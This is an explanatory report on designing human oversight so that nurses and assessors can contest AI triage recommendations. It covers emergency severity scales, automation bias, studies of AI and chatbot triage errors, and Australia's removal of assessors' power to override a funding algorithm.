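# Designing human oversight of AI triage so that reviewers can contest its recommendations

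## What it means to contest an AI triage recommendation

Triage is the sorting of people by urgency or need to decide who is seen first and what level of care they get. Emergency departments, telephone health lines and radiology units now use AI systems for part of this work. The software uses information about a patient to recommend an urgency level, and a staff member, the reviewer, usually has to approve the recommendation before it takes effect. At an emergency desk, the reviewer is the triage nurse. Hospitals rely on this approval step to catch the software's mistakes, but the step works only if the reviewer can contest the recommendation. Contesting a recommendation means forming a view of the case, disagreeing with the recommendation on that basis, and having the disagreement affect what happens to the patient.

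### How an emergency department sorts its patients

Most emergency departments in the United States use the Emergency Severity Index, which the physicians Richard Wuerz and David Eitel devised in 1998. It has five acuity levels, from 1 (most urgent) to 5 (least urgent). The Emergency Nurses Association's *Emergency Severity Index Handbook* (2023) gives the nurse four questions to answer in order. The first is whether the patient needs an immediate lifesaving intervention, such as help with breathing. If so, the patient is level 1 and the nurse skips the remaining questions. The second is whether the situation is high-risk, or the patient is newly confused or in severe pain or distress. If so, the patient is level 2. A typical case is a stable patient with chest pain that could be a heart attack. The third is how many kinds of resource the nurse expects the patient to use: none for level 5,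 one for level 4, and two or more for level 3. Any number of blood tests counts as one resource, while a blood test and an X-ray count as two. A cut that only needs stitches is level 4. The fourth question is about vital signs. An adult pulse above 100, for example, is a reason to reconsider the level and perhaps move the patient to a more urgent one.

The second and third questions require a forecast, which is why the Emergency Nurses Association intends the index for nurses with experience of both emergency care and triage. These nurses have three to five minutes to combine the complaint, the vital signs and the medical history, according to *Perceptions and attitudes of emergency department nurses toward artificial intelligence applications* (Mao, Liu and colleagues, 2026). The association cites studies in which nurses chose the correct level only 59% of the time, and another in which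 their accuracy on the high-risk question was about 43%.

A triage level determines only a patient's place in the queue. The Canadian and Australian scales attach an expected time to each level, but the Emergency Severity Index does not. How long a level 3 patient waits therefore depends on the other patients in the room and their levels, so a mistake about one patient affects the others.

Triage can err by rating a patient as less urgent than they are (under-triage) or more urgent (over-triage). In *Evaluation of Version 4 of the Emergency Severity Index*, Sax, Warton and colleagues (2023) measured both across 5.3 million adult visits to 21 emergency departments in Northern California by comparing the triage level assigned on arrival with the care each patient later needed. They counted 3.3% of visits as under-triaged and 28.9% as over-triaged. The index identified 66% of critically ill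 patients. This is a strict standard because it judges nurses' decisions using information nobody had at triage, and some of the "errors" were reasonable decisions that later proved wrong.

Under-triage harms the patient who is given the wrong level, while over-triage keeps that patient safe but makes others wait longer, because it takes up a bed, staff time and perhaps tests. *Emergency Department Triage Accuracy and Delays in Care for High-Risk Conditions* (Sax, Warton and colleagues, 2025), a later study of the same departments, looked at patients with a tear in the wall of the aorta, the body's main artery. Doctors ordered the drug that eases the strain on the artery after about 48 minutes for under-triaged patients, against 31 minutes for those with the right level, and the under-triaged patients spent about an hour longer in the department. Earlier research put the death rate from tears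 near the heart at 0.5% to 2% for every hour after symptoms begin. For one common type of heart attack, the study found no meaningful delay. Nurses in these departments have a standing rule to record the heart's electrical activity within minutes whenever they suspect a heart attack, so the patient gets the decisive test whatever the triage level. The harm of a wrong level comes largely from waiting, so a rule that lets patients get a key test without queuing can prevent much of it.

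A single accuracy figure describes any triage system poorly, because missing a critical illness and escalating a patient without need cause different harms. Software can reduce one error by accepting more of the other. In *Technological Integration in Triage With AI and Machine Learning*, Ashour and El-Banna (2026) projected that AI assistance might lead to 12 to 38 fewer missed cases of critical illness per 10,000 emergency visits, but 45 to 120 more unnecessary escalations. These projections rest on assumed thresholds, not observed results, but they illustrate the tradeoff that someone chooses when setting up the software and that the reviewer then has to work with.

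### Where AI enters

The simplest case is a suggested triage level at the emergency desk. *AI-Based Triage Decision Support* (Levin, Steinhart and colleagues, 2026) describes a system used in three US emergency departments. It estimates a patient's chance of needing critical care, emergency surgery or hospital admission from their age, sex, way of arriving, vital signs, main complaint and known medical problems. A high enough chance of critical care or emergency surgery produces a recommendation of level 1 or 2, and the chance of admission decides between levels 3, 4 and 5. Within seconds the nurse sees the recommended level and a reason in ordinary language, and can choose another level. After the departments adopted the system, the share of patients in levels 4 and 5 rose from 23.9% to 35.4%. The paper, some of whose authors work for the diagnostics companies Danaher and Radiometer, presents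 this as a gain because low-acuity patients can go to a fast track. It also means that many more patients now have a level at which an overlooked illness would be under-triage.

Patients who call or go online may reach the software before they reach a nurse. Duke Cancer Institute is extending an AI voice agent to all eight of its North Carolina sites after a pilot that cut the share of calls going directly to triage nurses by nearly two-thirds, according to Hughes (2026), in *Duke Cancer Institute to roll out AI agent to nurse triage line*. Basu (2026), in *AI Needs to Be Trained to Sort Patients Better*, points out that on patient portals and in chatbots the first estimate can determine whether someone reaches a clinician quickly, gets advice on self-care or waits unseen in an inbox. A nurse can contest how a call or message was sorted only if it reaches her, and then she usually has to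 judge from a voice or a text without seeing the patient.

Algorithms can reorder a radiologist's list of images by urgency. Kellogg Insight's *AI takes on triage* reports a comparison of two such algorithms by Itai Gurvich and Jan Van Mieghem, who study operations at Northwestern University. One algorithm diagnosed a chest X-ray and then ranked it, while the other ranked it directly. Direct ranking did better at reducing the harm from waiting, but it gives a reviewer no diagnosis to check against the image, only a position in a list. A radiologist who works from the top of that list will discover that an image was ranked too low only when she reaches it.

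Hospital wards use deterioration alerts, in which software recalculates each inpatient's risk as new measurements come in and notifies staff when the risk crosses a threshold. Most of the time the software sends no alert, which staff can easily take as a recommendation to carry on as before. In care-needs classification, a health or social service uses software to place people in bands of need, and the band determines how much nursing or home help each person gets. The reviewer may have days instead of minutes, but a wrong band can last until the next assessment.

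### Approving and contesting

Suppose a 68-year-old woman arrives with tiredness and an upset stomach. Her vital signs are normal, and the AI recommends level 3. One nurse reads the recommendation and accepts it. Another looks at the woman's colour, feels her pulse, asks when the tiredness began, decides that level 3 is right and also accepts it. The department's log would show the same entry for both nurses, although only the second examined the patient. If another patient had the same complaint and vital signs but was grey and sweating, the first nurse would accept level 3 again, while the second would move her to level 2.

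Both nurses gave formal approval, which is a recorded sign-off whether or not the person examined the case, but only one was able to contest the AI's recommendation. Yu (2026) makes the same distinction in *Preventive governance for patient‐centred medical AI*, arguing that having a clinician present does not by itself amount to oversight, and that clinicians need enough information and opportunity to understand a decision, step in and reverse its consequences.

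Nurses often misjudge triage levels without any software, so when they contest a recommendation, they will sometimes replace a good one with a worse one. *A Relational Framework for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Shared Decision Making* sensibly treats a disagreement between clinician and system as a diagnostic signal, a reason to check the inputs, look for what the software left out and, if the stakes justify it, get a second opinion.

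Automation bias and anchoring both make it harder for reviewers, even experienced clinicians, to contest a recommendation. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output, or its lack of output, over other available evidence. It leads to errors of commission, where a person acts on wrong advice, as when a nurse accepts level 4 for a patient who plainly looks like a level 2. It also leads to errors of omission, where a person fails to act because no advice came, as when a ward nurse notices that a patient is short of breath but does nothing because no alert has sounded. Anchoring is the pull of the first answer a person sees on their own judgement. It is harder to notice, as when a nurse who would have chosen level 2 unaided sees the AI's 4 and settles on 3. The log records an override, but the patient is still under-triaged.

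The idea that designers should build for disagreement comes from research on contestable AI. *Contestable Camera Cars* (2023) traces it through Hirsch and colleagues, who treated contestability as a deep property of systems in which people and machines decide together, and Almada, who wanted room for human intervention during development as well as after a decision. Much of that work focused on expert users. In *The four dimensions of contestable AI diagnostics*, Ploug and Holm (2020) focus on patients, and argue that they should be able to object to an AI diagnosis on the grounds of the data used, possible bias, the system's performance, or the division of labour between software and staff.

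### What the reviewer needs

Yu cites van de Sande and colleagues as saying that meaningful oversight depends on four things: epistemic capacity (being able to know), cognitive space (room to think), authority to decide, and interventions that have an effect. These become seven conditions when we apply them to a triage desk and take the screen and the workplace into account.

- The reviewer has to be able to spot the error, which takes some knowledge or observation that the software lacks. The inputs that Levin and colleagues list do not include skin colour or the effort of breathing, and the Emergency Nurses Association counts direct examination of such signs as the quickest way to judge whether a patient is stable. Hong, Crowder and colleagues, in *AI-enabled decision support systems for patient triage*, reviewed 40 studies and found that the inability of AI to quantify non-verbal cues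 was a major barrier to professionals' trust. Where the reviewer sees only what the software used, many errors will leave nothing to notice.
- She needs authority to change the outcome, which in some settings is also a legal duty of the organisation. A comment box that leaves the patient in the same queue does not provide it.
- There has to be time to look at the patient, and time to act on a disagreement once she has one.
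- She needs an independent view of the case. If the recommendation is the first thing she sees, anchoring may shape the very judgement that ought to check it.
- The evidence on the screen has to be usable, so that she can compare it with the patient. One of the Shanghai nurses whom Mao and colleagues interviewed explained that staff did not want to distrust AI, but did not know the logic behind its judgements. Asking the software to think again is a poor substitute. *A Relational Framework for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Shared Decision Making* cites a test of ten language models in which the question "Are you sure?", with no new clinical information, led to more changes from right to wrong than from wrong to right.
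- The controls should be even-handed. If accepting takes one click and overriding takes a form with a compulsory explanation, a busy nurse has a reason to accept that has nothing to do with the patient.
- Disagreeing has to be safe. Triage nurses already face colleagues who press them to lower a patient's level because the department is full, a practice that the Emergency Nurses Association calls dangerous. A recommendation on the screen gives those colleagues one more argument.

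The conditions for contesting a recommendation depend on one another. Nurses who have full authority to override the AI but no time to review its recommendations will mostly accept them. Even nurses with plenty of time will learn to accept them if they are reprimanded for every override.

### An example department

Fixed figures make it easier to see what these conditions mean in practice. The example department is invented. It is an emergency department with 240 arrivals a day and one triage nurse on duty at a time, who has four minutes for each patient. An AI system recommends a level for every arrival and under-triages 3% of them:

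240 × 0.03 = 7.2, or about seven patients a day.

Both figures are realistic. Four minutes is the middle of the range that Mao and colleagues give, and 3% is slightly below the under-triage rate that Sax and colleagues measured in Northern California, so the invented system does about as well as ordinary practice on this kind of error. It is also right often enough to earn a nurse's trust. Only about one in 33 arrivals is under-triaged, and those patients have the same sort of number on the screen as everyone else. If the nurse approves every recommendation, all seven under-triaged patients go into a slower queue than they should, and the day's record shows 240 human approvals.

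## Finding out which AI errors a reviewer can catch

Designers start by asking what the reviewer knows or sees that the AI does not. Sometimes the software lacks a fact that is obvious to anyone standing in front of the patient, and the nurse can supply it. When the software has all the relevant facts and still assigns the wrong triage level, the nurse has to judge the same information better than the software did. Some illnesses give no sign in the first few minutes, so nobody at the desk can catch those errors and the hospital needs another way to protect the patient.

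### What the reviewer can see, hear and ask

The nurse's advantage may lie in information the AI doesn't receive. The inputs that Levin and colleagues list don't include skin colour, the effort of breathing, how the patient walks and talks, whether she seems confused, what her daughter says has changed since yesterday, or which medicines she takes. A woman on beta-blockers, which slow the pulse, can lose a lot of blood while her pulse stays normal, so a nurse who asks about her medicines won't be reassured by that pulse.

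Records also have gaps. A visitor from another city may arrive with an empty list of medical problems, which gives the software the same input as a healthy patient would. The nurse often knows how far to trust the measurements because she took them. She may have seen the oxygen sensor slip on a cold finger, or know that the patient had just run in from the car park.

A nurse has these advantages only when she and the patient are in the same room. On the telephone she can hear the patient but not see them. In *Nurses’ experiences of text-based digital triage at primary healthcare centres in Sweden*, an interview study, nurses described relying on a "clinical ear" during calls, which meant listening to more than the words. They lost this when their health centres moved triage to written messages. Some were also uncomfortable with writing and felt less able to give care through it. Interviews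 cannot establish how many patients the nurses misjudged as a result, but the loss matters for any service that uses AI to sort messages, because the reviewer and the software read the same text. Most of what the reviewer can add comes from contacting the patient. If she cannot quickly telephone them, she can catch only the errors that show in the text.

### How current systems misjudge urgency

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a service for members of the public with health questions, on 7 January 2026. Within days, *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 30 medical scenarios. Each scenario had two versions, one with only symptoms and history and one that added findings such as vital signs and test results. Each of the resulting 60 vignettes had 16 variants, which combined two options for each of four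 details: the patient's race, the patient's sex, whether something stood in the way of getting care, and whether the patient passed on someone else's mistaken opinion of the symptoms. This produced 960 responses. Three physicians independently set the correct answers on a four-level scale, from staying at home to going to the emergency department now. Half the vignettes had one correct level, and the other half had two adjacent levels that a physician could defend.

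Where only one triage level was correct, the system did best in the middle of the scale and worst at the ends. It chose correctly for 93.0% of the cases that needed a doctor within weeks, but under-triaged in 33 of the 64 emergency responses (51.6%), advising people to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. Those 64 responses covered only two conditions, an asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood), and asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. When Ramaswamy and colleagues tried four textbook emergencies, including stroke and meningitis, the system did not under-triage in any of 128 responses. The test therefore gives a poor estimate of how often ChatGPT Health misses emergencies in general, but is more useful for identifying the kind it misses, where the danger lies in how the illness is likely to develop.

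The explanations that came with the asthma errors contained clues that could have helped a reviewer catch them. One response described the patient's slightly raised carbon dioxide as an early sign of poor ventilation, then discounted it, partly because the patient was "still speaking in full sentences". People having an asthma attack breathe fast, which normally lowers their carbon dioxide, so a raised level suggests that they are tiring. A nurse who knows this could catch the error from the text alone if she reads the reasons as well as the recommended level.

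Reassuring but irrelevant information caused another kind of failure. A 27-year-old patient said he had thought about taking a lot of pills. A banner with a crisis line appeared in all 16 responses when the message contained only his symptoms, but in none when it also contained normal blood results. A reviewer who knew about this weakness could look for it.

Ramaswamy and colleagues also tested anchoring, here meaning how the software's output changes after a remark such as a friend saying the symptoms are nothing serious. In the vignettes with two defensible levels, such remarks raised the share of shifted recommendations from 3.3% to 13.3%. They had no significant effect where only one level was correct. The researchers stress in their abstract that most shifts were towards less urgent care, but this was only 21 of 40, and nearly all the shifted recommendations stayed within what the physicians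 considered acceptable. Reviewers still have reason to watch for these remarks, because a nurse can discount a friend's opinion once she knows that it may affect the software's output.

Reviewers have fewer measurements to check in psychiatric triage. In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots*, Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues (2026) gave each chatbot 112 cases, each in a single message containing every relevant fact. The chatbots under-triaged 23 of 415 emergency responses (5.5%), each time recommending an assessment within 24 to 48 hours. The rate was 8.1% when measured against a clinician panel's ratings. The written rationales often mentioned severe deterioration or an inability to stay safe, then justified the lower level by the absence of some standard emergency sign, such as active suicidal intent or current violence. As in the asthma cases, the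 evidence against the recommendation was in the chatbot's own text. The confidence ratings would not have helped a reviewer, because the chatbots reported high confidence in all 23 errors.

Of the 786 wrong answers, 763 were over-triage, or about 33 for every missed emergency. The test had equal numbers of cases at each level, so the ratio would probably be higher in a real service, where routine cases outnumber emergencies. Most of a nurse's corrections to such a system would lower the level, and she would usually be right. That is poor practice for noticing the occasional patient whose level should be raised.

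If the software keeps erring in the same direction, it is better to adjust its settings than to have a nurse correct each case. Weilnhammer and colleagues found that the chatbots ranked the cases by urgency in much the same order and differed mainly in where they set the cutoffs between levels. When the researchers adjusted those cutoffs for each chatbot, accuracy improved and the chatbots missed no additional emergencies, although the researchers tested this only on reworded versions of the same cases. Three of the researchers work for Microsoft, which sells its own health assistant, though the main funding came from the UK AI Security Institute.

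Systems also differ in which errors they make. Jia, Omar and colleagues (2026) gave OpenEvidence, a tool for physicians, the same test as ChatGPT Health in *OpenEvidence errs on the safe side in a structured test*. Weilnhammer and colleagues report that OpenEvidence under-triaged 12.5% of emergencies overall, with a rate of 25% when the message contained only symptoms and zero when it included objective findings. For ChatGPT Health, adding those findings raised emergency under-triage from 46.9% to 56.2%, although the sample was too small to rule out chance. *Should we leave paediatric emergency triage to artificial intelligence?* tested two chatbots, both since replaced by newer versions, on the same children. ChatGPT 4o matched the physicians' triage level for 76.1% of the children and Grok 3 for 47.0%, while nurses matched it for 53.1%. A hospital therefore cannot take its list of likely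 errors from tests of another product.

### When the model reads the record better than physicians

A reviewer who has only the text may be at a disadvantage. *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2026) compared OpenAI's o1 model with two experienced physicians on 76 real patients from a Boston emergency department. The model and the physicians each listed up to five possible diagnoses at three points in the patient's stay, and two other physicians graded the lists without knowing their source. At triage, when the least information was available, o1's list contained the right diagnosis or one very close to it in 67.1% of cases, compared with 55.3% and 50.0% for the two physicians. The gap narrowed as more information came in, and by admission to the hospital the figures were 81.6% for o1 and 78.9% and 69.7% for the physicians.

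Nobody in the experiment assigned an urgency level, so the results don't show that AI is better than doctors at triage. Brodeur and colleagues acknowledge that emergency decisions often centre more on triage, immediate treatment and where to send the patient than on the exact diagnosis. The two physicians specialised in internal medicine, and triage nurses have different training. In a separate set of teaching cases, an early version of o1 listed a median of 92% of the diagnoses that a clinician must not miss, not significantly more than physicians listed.

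The physicians in the experiment also lacked a reviewer's main advantage, because they and the model worked from the written record without seeing or hearing the patient. The results are good evidence that a clinician who rereads the same notes will often do worse than the software, but they are little evidence about a nurse who can see that the patient is grey and sweating. OpenAI has replaced o1 several times since, so a reviewer who relies on text is probably at a greater disadvantage now.

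Average accuracy also offers limited help in planning a review. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model*, Wei Xing of the University of Sheffield pointed out that the study does not analyse where the model fails or for whom. Its errors might be concentrated among elderly patients, people who speak little English or people with unusual symptoms. A hospital would need to know this before telling its nurses which cases to check.

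### What Taylor and colleagues found about agreement

The best evidence from working emergency departments comes from *Impact of Artificial Intelligence–Based Triage Decision Support on Emergency Department Care*, by R. Andrew Taylor and colleagues (2025). They studied the system that Levin and colleagues later evaluated financially. It is a random forest, an older kind of machine learning that combines many decision trees. The study covered 174,648 visits to three departments and compared the 180 days before each department adopted the system with 180 days afterwards.

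The main result concerned patients who later needed intensive care or died in hospital. Nurses placed 78.8% of them in level 1 or 2 before the change and 83.1% after it. The overall share of patients in those two levels fell from about 27% to 25%, so the nurses did not find more of the sickest patients simply by putting more patients in those levels. The median stay in the department fell from 311 to 292 minutes, and Levin and colleagues attribute 15.6 of those 19 minutes to the system.

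These are good results, but the study has some weaknesses. It had no comparison group of departments that kept their old methods, so other changes over the same months could explain part of the improvement. Taylor and colleagues also did not follow patients after they left the emergency department. Beckman Coulter, a diagnostics company owned by Danaher, funded the research. Scott Levin and Jeremiah Hinson, two of the paper's authors, now work for Danaher and stand to earn royalties from the tool. Levin helped to develop it at Johns Hopkins University, according to Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Tool Developed to Assist with Triage in the Emergency Department* (2022).

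The most important finding for oversight is that nurses who often agreed with the AI generally did better than the AI alone, while those who often disagreed did worse than it on every measure. Nobody assigned nurses at random to agree or disagree, so this doesn't show that nurses should agree more often. *What if AI ran ER triage?* (2025) quotes Taylor and colleagues' own warning that the high-agreement nurses may simply have been better clinicians.

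A small calculation shows why that warning is serious. Suppose triage were a choice between urgent and not urgent, the AI chose correctly for 80% of patients, and two nurses worked without looking at the screen. One nurse is right 90% of the time and the other 60%, and their errors have nothing to do with the AI's. A nurse and the AI agree when both are right or both are wrong:

Stronger nurse: 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74

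Weaker nurse: 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.56

The better nurse agrees with the AI far more often, even though the AI influenced neither nurse. High agreement can be a sign of skill, but telling the weaker nurse to agree more would not make her more skilled.

Whenever a nurse accepts the recommendation, she and the AI give the patient the same level, so any difference between their results on the same patients must come from the cases where they disagreed. The high-agreement nurses did better than the AI only because their few overrides helped more than they hurt. The other nurses' overrides, taken together, did harm. If a hospital pushed every nurse to agree all the time, all of them would match the AI's results, which would be worse for the high-agreement nurses and better for the rest. The study cannot show which observations led to the good overrides, and a hospital needs to know that if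 it wants more of them.

### When the reviewer's change makes things worse

The low-agreement nurses are one piece of evidence that human judgement can add nothing, or do damage, and a study at the Mount Sinai health system in New York is another. Nover and colleagues (2025) asked triage nurses there to predict which patients would need admission, and compared their answers with those of a machine learning model trained on 1.8 million earlier visits. On 46,912 new visits, the model was right 85.4% of the time, against 81.6% for the nurses, and it identified 70.8% of the patients who were later admitted, against 64.8%, according to a summary by Epocrates, a medical reference service. Combining the nurses' predictions with the model's brought no improvement over the model alone. More than 500 nurses took part, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *AI can boost triage efficiency in emergency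 departments, Mount Sinai finds*, so they were not a handful of poor performers.

However, needing admission is different from needing urgent care. A frail man with a slow infection may be certain to need a bed and still be safe to wait an hour. Even though combining the nurse's judgment with the model's brought no benefit across nearly 47,000 visits, there could still be a small group of patients for whom the nurse was right and the model wrong. The study is a strong argument against adding a nurse's general impression of every patient to the model's prediction, but it doesn't settle whether she should override the model when she has seen something specific.

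Doctors in earlier experiments with GPT-4 did not reliably improve on the model's answers either. Brodeur and colleagues report that on six hard diagnostic cases, GPT-4 alone had a median score of 92%, doctors with access to it 76%, and doctors with ordinary reference material 74%. The doctors with access seem to have disregarded much of the model's correct advice. On a set of treatment decisions, doctors with GPT-4 scored 41% and GPT-4 alone 42%, which Xing thinks may mean the doctors deferred to the model.

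Overrides can also be unfair. In 2026, researchers built an algorithm that applies the Emergency Severity Index's criteria for choosing between levels 2 and 3, and compared its output with the levels that nurses assigned to patients of different racial and ethnic groups. They found disparities at every hospital after adjusting for the patients' condition and the setting, concentrated among patients whom the algorithm rated as lower risk but the nurses moved to the more urgent level. The researchers call this a "benefit of the doubt" pattern, in which nurses are more willing to raise the urgency level of a relatively stable patient who is white. Some of those upgrades may have been correct, since a nurse can see things that the written criteria miss. But if nurses are more willing to act on a vague worry for some patients than for others, the others wait longer.

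The example department shows how easily harm can outweigh benefit. Its AI under-triages 7.2 of 240 patients a day. Suppose the nurses correct half of these, but also wrongly lower the level of 2% of the other patients:

7.2 − 3.6 + (232.8 × 0.02) ≈ 8.3

The nurses caught half of the AI's mistakes, but more patients are under-triaged than if the nurses had accepted every recommendation. The AI makes many more correct recommendations than wrong ones, so wrongly changing even a small share of the correct ones can cancel out the nurses' corrections.

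The case for letting reviewers override the software rests on evidence that they do so more often when it is wrong. Some of that evidence comes from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where call screeners see a risk score from 1 to 20 before deciding whether to investigate a report of possible child abuse or neglect. For a time, a fault in the live system miscalculated some of the inputs, so screeners unknowingly saw wrong scores for some families. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova calculated the correct scores and compared them with the screeners' decisions. The screeners were less likely to follow the recommendation when the displayed score was wrong.

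This is only a partial answer to the Mount Sinai result. The screeners had heard the caller's account and could look at the family's records, so a miscalculated score could conflict with what they already knew. A model that gives too little weight to an ambiguous symptom may produce no such conflict. Still, the study shows that experienced staff in an ordinary working week can disagree with a system mainly where it is wrong, even if they don't know it is faulty.

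### Why expertise is not enough

A hospital probably can't secure that kind of selectivity just by appointing experienced reviewers. *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch et al., 2023) tested this by asking 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms and classify each one on a standard scale of suspicion. Each mammogram came with a suggested category, supposedly from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the next 40 were deliberately wrong. The table gives the share of mammograms that each group classified correctly.

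| Radiologists' experience | Correct suggestion | Wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (11 readers) | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced (11 readers) | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced (5 readers) | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups performed nearly equally when the AI's suggestions were correct. When the suggestions were wrong, the most experienced readers did about twice as well as the others but still misclassified more than half of the images. That group had only five members, so the exact figure is uncertain, but the drop in its accuracy is too large to dismiss. These readers interpreted such images professionally, and the images contained the evidence they needed.

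Training people about AI does not remove the problem either. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), Qazi and colleagues report a randomised trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan who had all completed 20 hours of AI training, including how to evaluate AI output critically. Each physician worked through six written cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT. Half received only sound advice, while the other half received advice with errors planted in three of the six cases. Although the physicians were free to ignore the advice, diagnostic accuracy averaged 73.3% in the group given flawed advice and 84.9% in the other group, a difference of 14 percentage points after adjustment.

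The Allegheny screeners did better than these two groups, most likely because they had a conversation with a caller to go on as well as the software's output. The radiologists had an image with the suggestion already attached, and the physicians had a written case. A triage nurse is closer to the screeners if she examines the patient, and closer to the radiologists if she reads the recommendation and looks at the patient only to confirm it. Her task is harder than any of these experiments in one respect, because she has less reason to stay alert. The radiologists met a wrong suggestion in 12 of 40 cases and the physicians in three of six, while in the example department only about one recommendation in 33 under-triages the patient.

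### Whether the skill lasts

Nurses who can catch an error in the system's first month of use may miss the same kind of error two years later. They learned to recognise a sick patient by making the judgement themselves thousands of times, and a system that makes it first takes away some of that practice.

The clearest warning comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. Four Polish centres introduced an AI system that marks possible growths on the video. Budzyń and colleagues, in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), compared only examinations done without AI, before and after the system was introduced. The share in which the doctor found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% of 795 examinations to 22.4% of 648. The doctors were experienced, and each comparison period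 lasted only three months.

The researchers did not assign patients at random, and the later patients may have differed in ways that the adjustments missed. A doctor used to coloured boxes on the video may also search less carefully without them, which would be a lapse of attention more than a loss of skill. The risk to a hospital is much the same either way. The colonoscopy doctors kept looking at every image, whereas a triage nurse who accepts a level without assessing the patient gets no practice. The research discussed here includes no comparable measurement for triage nurses, so a department should record how well its nurses triage without AI before it switches the system on, and again at intervals afterwards. Regular shifts without the recommendation would give nurses practice and provide these measurements.

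### Listing the catchable errors before deployment

A hospital can find out much of this by running a silent trial before any nurse sees a recommendation. The software assigns a triage level to every arriving patient but shows it to nobody, and the nurses triage as usual.

1. Write down every input the software receives, how it gets there and how old it may be. Next to it, write what the reviewer can see, hear or ask at that particular desk. Do this separately for telephone and written triage.
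2. During the silent trial, have nurses note anything about a patient that worried or reassured them, such as colour, breathing, speech or a relative's remark. Ordinary records rarely contain these details, so nobody can reconstruct them later.
3. Collect the patients whom the software under-triaged. Use the care they later needed to find candidates, then ask experienced nurses whether the higher level was justified by what anyone could have known at the time.
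4. For each of these patients, record where the clue was: in the patient, in the text that the software used, or nowhere. Check whether particular groups of patients turn up more often than others.
5. Add invented cases that probe known weaknesses: an illness that is getting worse, a friend's false reassurance, a normal test result that has nothing to do with the danger.
6. Decide who is to deal with each kind of error. Give the reviewers a short list of the signs that the software misses, and ask them to look for those signs in every patient. Send repeated errors in one direction to the people who configure the software.
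7. Do it again after each software update, because the new version may make different mistakes.

In the example department, 14 days of silent running would produce about 100 under-triaged patients (7.2 × 14 = 100.8). Suppose the nurses' notes contain a clue for 45 of them, the software's own text contains one for another 25, and there was no usable clue for the remaining 30. Even a perfect reviewer could catch at most 70% of these errors. No change to the screen would help the nurse find the other 30%, about two patients a day, at the desk. Their safety depends on somebody checking them again while they wait.

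## Giving the reviewer authority to change the outcome

A reviewer who finds an error can help the patient only if she has the authority to correct it. Australia's system for assessing older people's care needs is the clearest example of review without that authority. Since November 2025, its assessors have had to accept the funding level that an algorithm calculates for ongoing home care, even when they think it is wrong. The algorithm applies fixed rules, and the government says it is not AI. The case is still relevant to AI triage because the restriction comes from legislation and official instructions, which would bind assessors equally if a machine learning model had calculated the level.

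### How Australia's assessors lost their override

Support at Home, Australia's national programme that pays for care in older people's homes, began on 1 November 2025. An assessor visits or telephones the older person and enters the findings in the Integrated Assessment Tool. One algorithm then assigns one of eight funding levels for ongoing care. Another assigns a priority category, which affects how long the person waits for that care. The Australian National Audit Office's *Aged Care Single Assessment System* describes the funding algorithm as "rules-based".

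The funding algorithm has three steps, according to the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *FOI 26-2690 documents related to the Integrated Assessment Tool* (2026), internal papers released under freedom-of-information law. It first considers what the person can do unaided, then how far their existing help covers their needs, and finally "compounding factors" that make their care more complex than that of others with similar abilities. In October 2025 an official noted that the published rules set out the first two steps but not the equations behind the third. An assessor therefore could not work out from the rules why someone had received level 3.

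A wrong result can affect someone for a long time. The Inspector-General of Aged Care's submission to the Senate, *Inquiry into the Support at Home Program* (2026), reports a median of 347 days between applying for care and starting ongoing services. The target wait after an assessment ranges from one month to seven or eight months, depending on the priority category.

The designers had planned for the assessor to have a say. The department collected about 22,000 assessments in a 2023 trial and asked the consultancy Taylor Fry to review the data. Taylor Fry thought it prudent to run such a system for a period before using it to determine anyone's funding. The consultants also considered that a person might still make the final funding decision, and did not examine whether the system was good enough to work without one. In May 2025 the official guide still allowed assessors to accept or adjust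 the tool's results, according to the aged-care news site HelloCare (2025).

The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Aged Care Assessment Manual* (2025) replaced earlier guidance on the day the programme began. According to officials' talking points for that week, the tool's result for ongoing home support "must be accepted by the assessor". HelloCare (2026) reports that Lynda Henderson, a consultant who served on the working group that helped design the tool, called this a fundamental betrayal of what the group had intended. Senators heard at a 2026 hearing that, in the lead-up to the 2024–25 budget, the government had decided to remove the override. If so, it made that decision about a year before assessors were promised in the guide that they could adjust the results.

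Assessors still have the override function on their screens. They may use it to recommend residential care or certain short-term services, such as end-of-life care, but not to move someone from level 3 to level 4, which is the decision they are most likely to dispute. When they use it, the system prompts them for a reason. The department also told assessment organisations that it would monitor overrides as part of managing their contracts, though it promised to start with a "supportive and educational approach".

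A second official, the assessment delegate, formally approves each decision. The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *My Aged Care Assessor Portal User Guide 10* (2026) says clinical delegates can approve every classification level, but the law lets them approve only the level the algorithm has produced. At the hearing, Senator David Pocock asked what the delegate was for. Julia Atkinson, a senior official, answered that the delegate checks that the assessor has filled in the tool properly, according to The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for*. She said the assessor's own decision is to run the algorithm and confirm that the answers describe the person accurately.

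The safeguard in Atkinson's answer does protect against wrong data, but it lets an assessor contest only the facts that go into the tool, not its conclusion. The algorithm doesn't use the notes she writes in free-text fields. If she writes that a man can dress himself but wanders out of the house at night, the note may shape his support plan without affecting his funding.

### The case for consistency

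The government had a serious reason for limiting discretion. Greg Pugh, another senior official, told the hearing that under the old system, people with similar needs had received very different help depending on where they lived and who assessed them. Assessors approved about 20–25% of home care packages at level 4, the highest, but up to 60% in some parts of the country. Some people received more funding than they needed, and providers and clients built up $4 billion in unspent funds. When money is limited, a generous assessor in one town can leave less for people elsewhere, much as over-triage makes other patients wait.

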